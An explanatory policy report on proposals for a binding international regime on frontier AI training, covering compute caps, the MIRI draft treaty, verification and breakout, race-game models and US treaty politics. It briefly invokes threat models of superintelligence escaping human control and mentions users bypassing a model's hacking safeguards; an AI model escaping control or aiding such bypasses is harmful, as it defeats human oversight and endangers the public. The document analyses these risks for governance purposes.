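# Who would support a binding global regime on frontier AI training, and what they would pay to enforce it

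## What a binding regime on frontier training would demand

Frontier training is the process that produces the most capable AI models of the day. A developer runs thousands of specialised chips over text and other data for weeks or months to produce a model it can sell, release or keep. A binding regime would set rules for that process that states must follow by law, with ways to check compliance and penalties for violations. In December 2026, neither such a regime nor any binding limit on training existed. Proposals ranged from one company's promise to wait two weeks before using a new model in its own research to a draft treaty that could halt AI development for decades.

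Treaty drafters often state a limit in compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI models. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models of the US company Anthropic use about 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on about 60 tokens for each. That would mean 27 trillion tokens and a training run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Total FLOP is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before the run begins, and inspectors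 can count the chips that supply it, since they are expensive and hard to make.

### What "binding" adds

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all tasks) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Like any declaration, the statement did not oblige anyone to act, including governments.

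A voluntary commitment goes further because it promises particular conduct, but whoever makes it can withdraw it. Anthropic's chief executive made such a commitment in September 2026, when the heads of several rival AI companies called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right on this point, because an evaluator may have the same access as a bank supervisor, but the supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank. Amodei does not really dispute this, since he also wants governments to require the same access at other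 frontier companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both waits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimated delays from the voluntary wait were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the voluntary figures assume that the company keeps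 waiting throughout the period of fastest progress. That is a large assumption, because a company has the most to lose from waiting when a rival is close behind, and one that has only promised to wait is free to stop then.

Even a law of this kind binds only the companies within one country's reach. Under a binding international regime, each state owes compliance to the other states and must also pass and enforce laws that hold its own companies to the rules. Domestic laws without the obligation between states do not last long, according to estimates by those who want a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere,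 the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper that includes the full text of a treaty. MIRI is a US nonprofit whose researchers regard a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk that superintelligence escapes human control. The treaty is among the strictest proposals, and it is a useful example because a milder regime would need most of the same parts in weaker form.

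The draft's central provision is a training cap, a legal limit on the FLOP used in one training run. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.

That cap is low enough to forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. The newest models exceed it by much more, though by less than many observers had supposed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported on 5 December that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, had disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many far less. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the MIRI cap, and some of the models may have taken more. Nesov's guess is about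 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's largest released model, three hundred times the cap, and about 1.5 × 10^27 for the generation after it.

The disclosure narrows the gap between what a cap would allow and what developers do, but it also means that a violator needs fewer chips and has less to hide. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that even with the efficiency gains of 2026 a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Anthropic's largest model of earlier in the year. If so, monitoring that starts at 10^22 FLOP would leave a good deal of room, much more than monitoring only the largest clusters.

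Research would shrink the hundredfold gap between the cap and 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), a run just under the cap would yield a model as good as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. A single invention can speed this up further. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about seven. So the draft also bans research that advances general AI capabilities or would undermine verification, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They say they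 dislike restricting research, but without the ban the cap would work for only a few years, and they want one that can last for decades.

Verification means the inspections, records and technical checks by which parties learn whether others comply. Under the draft, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in two weeks but take about four years to reach the cap. The chip limit therefore makes it fairly hard to reach the cap outside monitored centres, but does little to prevent unmonitored training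 above the monitoring threshold.

Members would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, so states that stay outside would lose access to chips. Members would also let states that join use permitted AI infrastructure. Under the draft, they would respond to violators first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. They could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work by other means, which is broad enough to cover sabotage and military force. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and each would run its own checks on the other. They are the pivotal states, whose refusal would make the regime ineffective.

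The rules for ending the halt are the least specific part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions could lift once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend), experts agree that the methods work, controls against misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project exists to continue development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a date or a numerical threshold, so a government that signed would not know how long the halt would last.

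The draft also compromises by letting existing chips keep running existing models, because destroying the chips would throw away the benefits of AI that people already use. This shortens the time needed for breakout, a party's secret or open return to prohibited training to gain a lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it might need little time to resume training, so the other members would have to notice and react quickly.

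The paper lists further drawbacks: the loss of beneficial AI, some openings for authoritarian abuse, the end of the American technological lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspection, and losses for industry and financial markets. It also concedes that the political will does not exist, so it proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding the full restrictions later. Arms control has usually developed this way, but the staged approach is in tension with the paper's own warning that every year of delay spreads more chips and better algorithms, which makes the full restrictions harder to verify.

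### Four levels of agreement

Governments could sign a far smaller agreement. In a September essay, Amodei ranked four kinds of agreement between the United States and its adversaries by how hard each would be to reach. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), lists them.

1. **A ban on narrow dangerous uses.** Governments would outlaw a few obviously dangerous things, such as using AI to produce biological weapons or letting users do so.
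2. **Shared testing before release.** Each side would test new models for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
3. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Governments would restrain the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
4. **Full pacing, or a pause.** Governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

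Roughly, the harder a measure is to achieve, the more a government has to reveal and forgo. A ban on narrow uses doesn't weaken anyone's position in the race. Shared testing gives outsiders access to unreleased models but doesn't limit how capable those models can be, and a developer can avoid it by keeping its best model in-house. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published capability data included three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, and the November model scored well above the best model it sold. Testing before release would not have covered any of them while they remained inside the company.

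Amodei defended the speed limit by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could add much safety. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Missiles can be counted, but nobody has settled how to measure the speed of AI progress, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could respect a loss limit and still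 improve its models at that later stage. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. A treaty would have to choose one of these measures to define a violation.

The MIRI draft is an extreme version of full pacing. Most people who talk about pacing mean deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it, which is much milder than what the draft proposes.

The public positions of late 2026 do not suggest that a party that accepts three of the four levels is likely to accept the fourth. Amodei wants speed limits written into law, but in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that pacing was well worth the downsides and that progress would stay rapid. The policy analyst Dean Ball signed a public letter in favour of pacing. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi,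 quotes Ball as saying that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. All three men would answer yes if asked whether AI should be slowed down, but those answers would not be evidence that they support a cap at 10^24 FLOP.

Those who want the strictest measures do not always value weaker ones, either. Lifland, who wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then a negotiated slowdown with China, welcomes the 60 to 90 day wait as a first step, but the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström is more critical. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it left him nearly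 speechless.

There is a break between levels because people want different things from an agreement. A narrow ban and shared testing give someone who mainly fears biological weapons most of what they want, and little reason to sacrifice more for a stricter agreement, but they offer almost nothing to someone who fears losing control of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that a halt might attract people who don't have that fear but worry about mass unemployment or unstable relations between the great powers. Some people object more to who writes the rules than to how strict they are. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained in a written response to Amodei's essay that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the limits.

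### What each party would give up

The losses would fall unevenly, partly because the chips are concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Inspectors who count chips would therefore spend most of their time in the United States. China has less capacity to open to inspection or shut down, and would mainly give up the chance to catch up.

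| Party | Under shared testing and a speed limit | Under a cap like MIRI's |
|---|---|---|
| The leading state (United States) | Sole control over when its companies release and use new models; some of its lead | The lead itself, and secrecy about most of the world's AI data centres |
| The chasing state (China) | Secrecy about unreleased models; some speed in catching up | The chance to overtake; secrecy about its chips and researchers |
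| Middle powers and developing countries | Earlier access to the newest models | Frontier programmes of their own, and free purchase of chips, under rules set first by two other states |
| Frontier developers | Weeks or months of head start; confidentiality towards testers | The next generation of models and the revenue from it |
| Chipmakers and data-centre owners | Little directly | Sales to non-members, and large clusters outside monitored sites |
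| AI researchers | Immediate use of the newest models in their work | Freedom to work on more capable general AI |
| The public | Some months of benefit from better models | Better general models, possibly for decades |

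## How a government weighs joining against racing

If a pivotal state refuses to join a regime, the race goes on. Its government therefore has to compare restraint by everyone with a race, and cannot hope to enjoy other countries' restraint for free, as a small country might. It gains by joining if

Δp·L > G + I + c·D − T

The left side is the expected benefit. Δp is how much the regime would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and L is what the state would lose in one. The right side is the cost. G is the gains the state forgoes by limiting its own training, such as revenue, military advantage and scientific discoveries. I is the cost of inspection, including any secrets that leak. c is the chance that a rival breaks out undetected, and D is the loss if that happens. T is any side payment, meaning money, technology or access that others offer the state for joining.

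Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and no cabinet formally adds them up, but the formula helps distinguish disagreements that sound alike. One American official may oppose a treaty because she thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, while another opposes it because he expects China to cheat, and better inspections might persuade only the second.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that a state would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values in a catastrophe, and that the regime would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. The benefit of joining is 0.08 × 1,000 = 80. In return, the state forgoes gains of 40, gives up 5 for inspection and faces a 10% chance of losing 200 to a breakout, an expected loss of 20. The total loss is 65, which is less than the benefit, so the state joins.

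A sceptical government with the same costs thinks the regime would cut the risk only from 5% to 1%. Its benefit is therefore 40, which is less than the cost, so it refuses to join. If better detection cuts c to 2%, the cost falls to 49, which is still more than the benefit. Adding a side payment of 10 lowers the cost to 39, and the government joins.

A state's position in the race changes G. A leader might forgo 70 and a laggard only 10.

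| Government | Cost if c = 10% | Cost if c = 2% | If alarmed (benefit 80) | If sceptical (benefit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (G = 70) | 95 | 79 | Joins only if c = 2% | Refuses |
| Evenly placed (G = 40) | 65 | 49 | Joins | Refuses |
| Laggard (G = 10) | 35 | 19 | Joins | Joins |

A sceptical leader is hard to persuade, because even with good detection it would want a payment of more than 39 to join. Joining leaves an alarmed leader only 15 worse off than racing when c is 10%, and it leaves an alarmed laggard 45 better off, so the laggard could pay the leader to join and both would still gain. Strong fear in one government can make up for weak fear in the other if the more fearful government is willing to pay.

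The laggard's low G rests on the assumption that it expects to lose the race anyway. If it could catch up by cutting corners, joining would mean giving up the chance to overtake, which might be worth a great deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment was a game, so governments may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that a trailing state would be easier to sign up than the states ahead of it.

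Tighter inspection raises I but lowers c. In the example, cutting c from 10% to 2% saves 16, so tighter inspection is worthwhile if it adds less than 16 to I.

Beliefs about how powerful AI will become affect nearly every term in the inequality. An official who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage will set G and D very high. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that this belief also makes the race look more dangerous, because it heightens the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They are right that an official cannot consistently raise one side of the inequality without raising the other, but this does not settle which side grows faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed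 unacceptable. In the units of the example, such a government would put its loss from joining above 100.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

The formula compares a regime with a race, but a member might do even better by signing and then cheating. Whether cheating looks better depends on what the member expects its rival to do. Game theorists distinguish three relevant situations.

- In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.
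- In a **stag hunt**, each state prefers restraint if the other holds back, but will race if the other races. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who go after rabbits if they doubt each other.
- In a game of **chicken**, each state wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather hold back than have both race.

An agreement can survive in a stag hunt as long as each side is confident that the other will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, it also needs penalties, because a state would gain by cheating even if it were sure its rival would comply.

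Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out where the boundary lies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in their definition, AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path towards it. The country that arrives first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, here called k, for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

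(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k

and in a stag hunt when k is the larger. The left side is the extra prize that a country can expect if it races while the other holds back.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between first and second place is 80 and x is 20%. A country that races while its rival complies then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 and racing adds two percentage points of risk, k is 20, which is less than that gain, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing adds three points, k is 30, which exceeds the gain, and they are in a stag hunt. One percentage point of perceived risk can therefore determine whether a country would cheat or comply when its rival complies.

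A post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, derives a similar threshold from simpler payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone wins a prize W with probability 1 − q, and causes a catastrophe of size d with probability q. Building is tempting only while (1 − q)W exceeds q·d, which means

q < 1 / (1 + d/W)

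If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 50% to deter a government from racing. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure holds only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than victory is good.

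Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but a state still has to worry about being the only one to comply. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is at least (1 − q)W/(q·d). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that minimum is 81% when q is 12% and 44% when q is 20%. A government that is barely worried enough to sign therefore needs much better inspections than a frightened one does.

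The post quotes the best-known argument against a treaty, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breakout is too easy. If he is right, c and D are both large, and few governments will be frightened enough to sign. But an agreement's rules affect how easy breakout is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing possible agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a brief lead is not decisive, and that cheaper monitoring and a faster response can make it last longer.

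Abraham and colleagues think that the game of chicken is an implausible model for AGI, but this depends on their assumption that one racing country creates as much danger as two, which they list as something future work could change. Suppose that one racer exposes each country to 10 units of danger and two racers expose each to 40, perhaps because each pushes the other to skip tests. A country still gains by racing alone, since 24 is more than 10. It loses by joining a race that the other country has already begun, since that adds 30 units of danger for a gain of 24. Those are the payoffs of chicken, in which a country benefits if it convinces the other that it will race no matter what.

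The model also assumes that both countries see the same risk. If instead one thinks racing adds two points of risk and the other thinks it adds three, the less worried country will race regardless. The more worried country foresees this and races too. Unless one side can pay or punish the other, the less worried of the two pivotal states decides the outcome.

Waiting can make the bargain harder. In a repeated version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each country can threaten to abandon restraint permanently if the other cheats. The threat can deter cheating if AGI is probably many rounds away and the countries earn more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. When AGI is close, the threat is weaker because few rounds remain in which to punish cheating. A government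 that waits for clearer evidence of danger may get it only after the threat has lost most of its effect.

### What the race models find

Much of this work goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow it down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

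1 − μ/(e·n)

or zero if μ is at least e·n. The danger grows with the number of teams and with enmity, and shrinks when capability matters more than risk-taking. With μ = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
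| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. This may be weaker evidence against inspections than it first appears, because the teams in the model choose their safety level only once, have no agreement to enforce, and cannot respond to each other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. They find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A regime with inspectors is closer to this model than to one in which each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

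In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Restraint cannot last when this risk is low, and unconditional racing is no longer stable when it is high. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt. In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races ends up with a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to stop either firm from slowing down first, even though both would be better off pacing. The model's players are profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

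Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than defeat by the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that limit. Two states either race, with a 15% risk that the winner's superintelligence escapes control, or pause, with no such risk. C is the cost of that catastrophe, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

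- Below C ≈ 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be so sure that a sprint would win.

If one state is well ahead, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. It takes a greater fear of catastrophe to stop the laggard than to stop the frontrunner, which is the opposite of the worked example above. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues include the laggard's chance of winning, which the worked example ignores. Their paper also understates what a state would give up under a moratorium, because a state that pauses in their model can still go on to win, and more safely. G would be higher under a ban that might last for decades.

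Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race already under way. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result for companies, which race if the market is large enough, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

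Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they model a choice made before the race begins. What each player expects of the other matters more. If a rival will deploy regardless, holding back does not reduce the danger, and Δp is close to zero. A binding regime is meant to change that expectation, so Tan's result is a strong argument against restraint by one country but a weak one against a regime with credible checks. Tan also argues that even under such a regime, verification slows the race during development but leaves the endgame unstable because of the danger of breakout. Sharing the winner's prize would help by lowering both the temptation to cheat and the loss from being cheated.

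None of these models establishes how large Δp really is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) comes closest, but its inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Gan presents as a scenario, not an estimate. In that example, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that a common rule on how much compute goes to research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. A reduction of 71 percentage points would justify almost any sacrifice required to join.

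Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Between countries, restraint by one side can even increase the risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, domestic rules that make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe raise the global chance of one if the follower keeps racing.

### States are not single actors

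All the models of rivalry between states treat a government as a single actor with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. An American administration also wants to win the next presidential election, and what helps it win may harm the country in the long run.

In the earlier example, the evenly placed, alarmed state gains 80 by joining at a cost of 65. Its president might count only half of the benefit, because the rest would come after the term ends, but all of the cost, because companies and investors would complain at once. The president would then compare 40 with 65 and refuse a treaty that is good for the country. To outsiders, this refusal would look like scepticism about the risk, but better evidence of danger would do less to change it. Personal stakes can also distort the choice. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that, for an individual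 leader, fast progress could mean the difference between dying of old age and living far longer.

There is evidence that domestic pressure works this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) identifies money already committed as another source of pressure, citing an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An investor who has paid for fast growth has a large G regardless of the national figure.

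Divided interests within a country also raise c. A government may sign in good faith and still fail to control every company and agency on its territory, so its rival has to allow for violations the government doesn't know about.

The objection is a sound criticism of using one inequality for a whole country, but it does not show that agreements are impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union both had arms industries and officials who distrusted the other side, yet in 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. A better approach applies the inequality separately to each person or group that can block a treaty. Some side payments would then have to go to a domestic industry or region instead of a foreign state. A treaty worth 15 to the nation can still fail if it leaves one group with a veto 5 worse off and nobody compensates that group.

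## How the US president, Congress and party factions decide

The US president can refuse to negotiate or sign an agreement, and 34 of the 100 senators can reject a treaty. Forty-one senators can stop an ordinary bill by prolonging debate (the filibuster). A majority of the House of Representatives can also stop a bill, including one that forces American companies to obey a treaty.

### Three legal routes

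Under international law, any of three kinds of agreement can bind the United States. They differ in who has to approve them at home.

| Route | Approval needed | Republican senators needed in 2027 | How the United States can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | 11 | Presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of both houses, usually after 60 senators vote to end debate | 4 | Depends on the law that approves it |
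| Executive agreement | The president alone | None | A later president can drop it |

The Republican numbers are based on every senator voting and all 56 members of the incoming Democratic caucus voting yes. The seat count comes from *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026).

The US cannot join a binding global regime without the president's support. Congress can pass domestic limits over a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it cannot make a president negotiate with China.

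An executive agreement is the quickest kind to make, but a later president can easily leave it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could set a similar restriction on leaving an AI agreement, though a court might not uphold it.

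Congress could also object to an executive agreement on legal grounds. A 1961 law requires a treaty or legislation for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether a frontier model is an armament, but senators who describe AI as the key to military power would have a good argument that a training cap needs their votes.

Biden's 2023 order on AI used an existing defence production law to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president can perhaps require reports this way, but a cap with inspections and criminal penalties almost certainly needs a new statute. So even if a treaty won 67 votes in the Senate, the House would also have to pass legislation before the government could stop a company's training run in the US.

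### How the Senate rejected the test ban

A president can sign a treaty and still fail to bind the country, as happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal with other treaties first. Democrats pressed for a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold one within two weeks. They accepted before they had enough support to approve the treaty.

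When supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty realised that they would lose, Clinton asked for a delay and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate had fixed the date of the vote by unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused to change it. On 13 October 1999 the treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 senators against and one voting "present".

The opponents mainly argued that other countries could hide very small tests from the monitoring network, and that the United States might need tests of its own to be sure its old warheads still worked. An AI treaty would face very similar objections. A violator might hide a training run, which is easier if good models need less compute than people thought, and the military might want a better model than the cap allows.

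At least 14 of the 62 senators who signed did not vote for the treaty but would have preferred to keep it alive, so a slower process might have produced a better result. The treaty's merits were only part of the reason it failed. Clinton had not spent the preceding two years winning over Republicans, and many of them had little wish to give him a victory when the vote came.

The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and voluntarily kept to this for decades after the vote. But it did not get the treaty's on-site inspections of other countries, because the treaty cannot enter into force until the United States and several other holdouts ratify it.

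Democrats will control the Senate's committees from January 2027, so no Republican chairman can repeat what Helms did, but winning enough votes will be harder. In 1999 no Democrat voted against the test ban and four Republicans supported it. The same pattern in the new Senate would give an AI treaty 60 votes, just enough to end a filibuster on an ordinary bill but seven short of the 67 needed for a treaty. Unless a president can win over 11 Republicans, a congressional-executive agreement is the better route.

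### What the administration says and does

Within days, Trump rejected the September 2026 calls for slower AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called the warnings "a hoax" and ruled out robots taking over the world. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

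Trump did leave a little room for limits on AI. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying "We can put guardrails", before he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen.

If Trump means what he says about the danger, he thinks a regime would hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the inequality from the previous section, Δp is then close to zero, and he should join only if

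T > G + I + c·D

Other parties would have to give him more than he would lose by joining. Better inspections would reduce that loss, but they could not persuade him by themselves.

His actions fit this less well than his words do. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called "a marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. But the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It asks developers for voluntary early access to their models and says it is not intended to create a licensing or permit system.

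Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Under the version he signed, the government asks for 30 days to conduct a review before release.

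Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took a far more forceful step, using export-control law to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government feared that users could bypass safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, but it turned the models off for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

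So the administration will restrict a frontier model when it sees a concrete security threat, but it refuses a standing rule on when to act. A treaty would take away that discretion, which is a drawback for any president and probably a major one for the current president. The precedent is also limited, because export controls govern who may receive a model and do not stop a company from training the next one in the United States.

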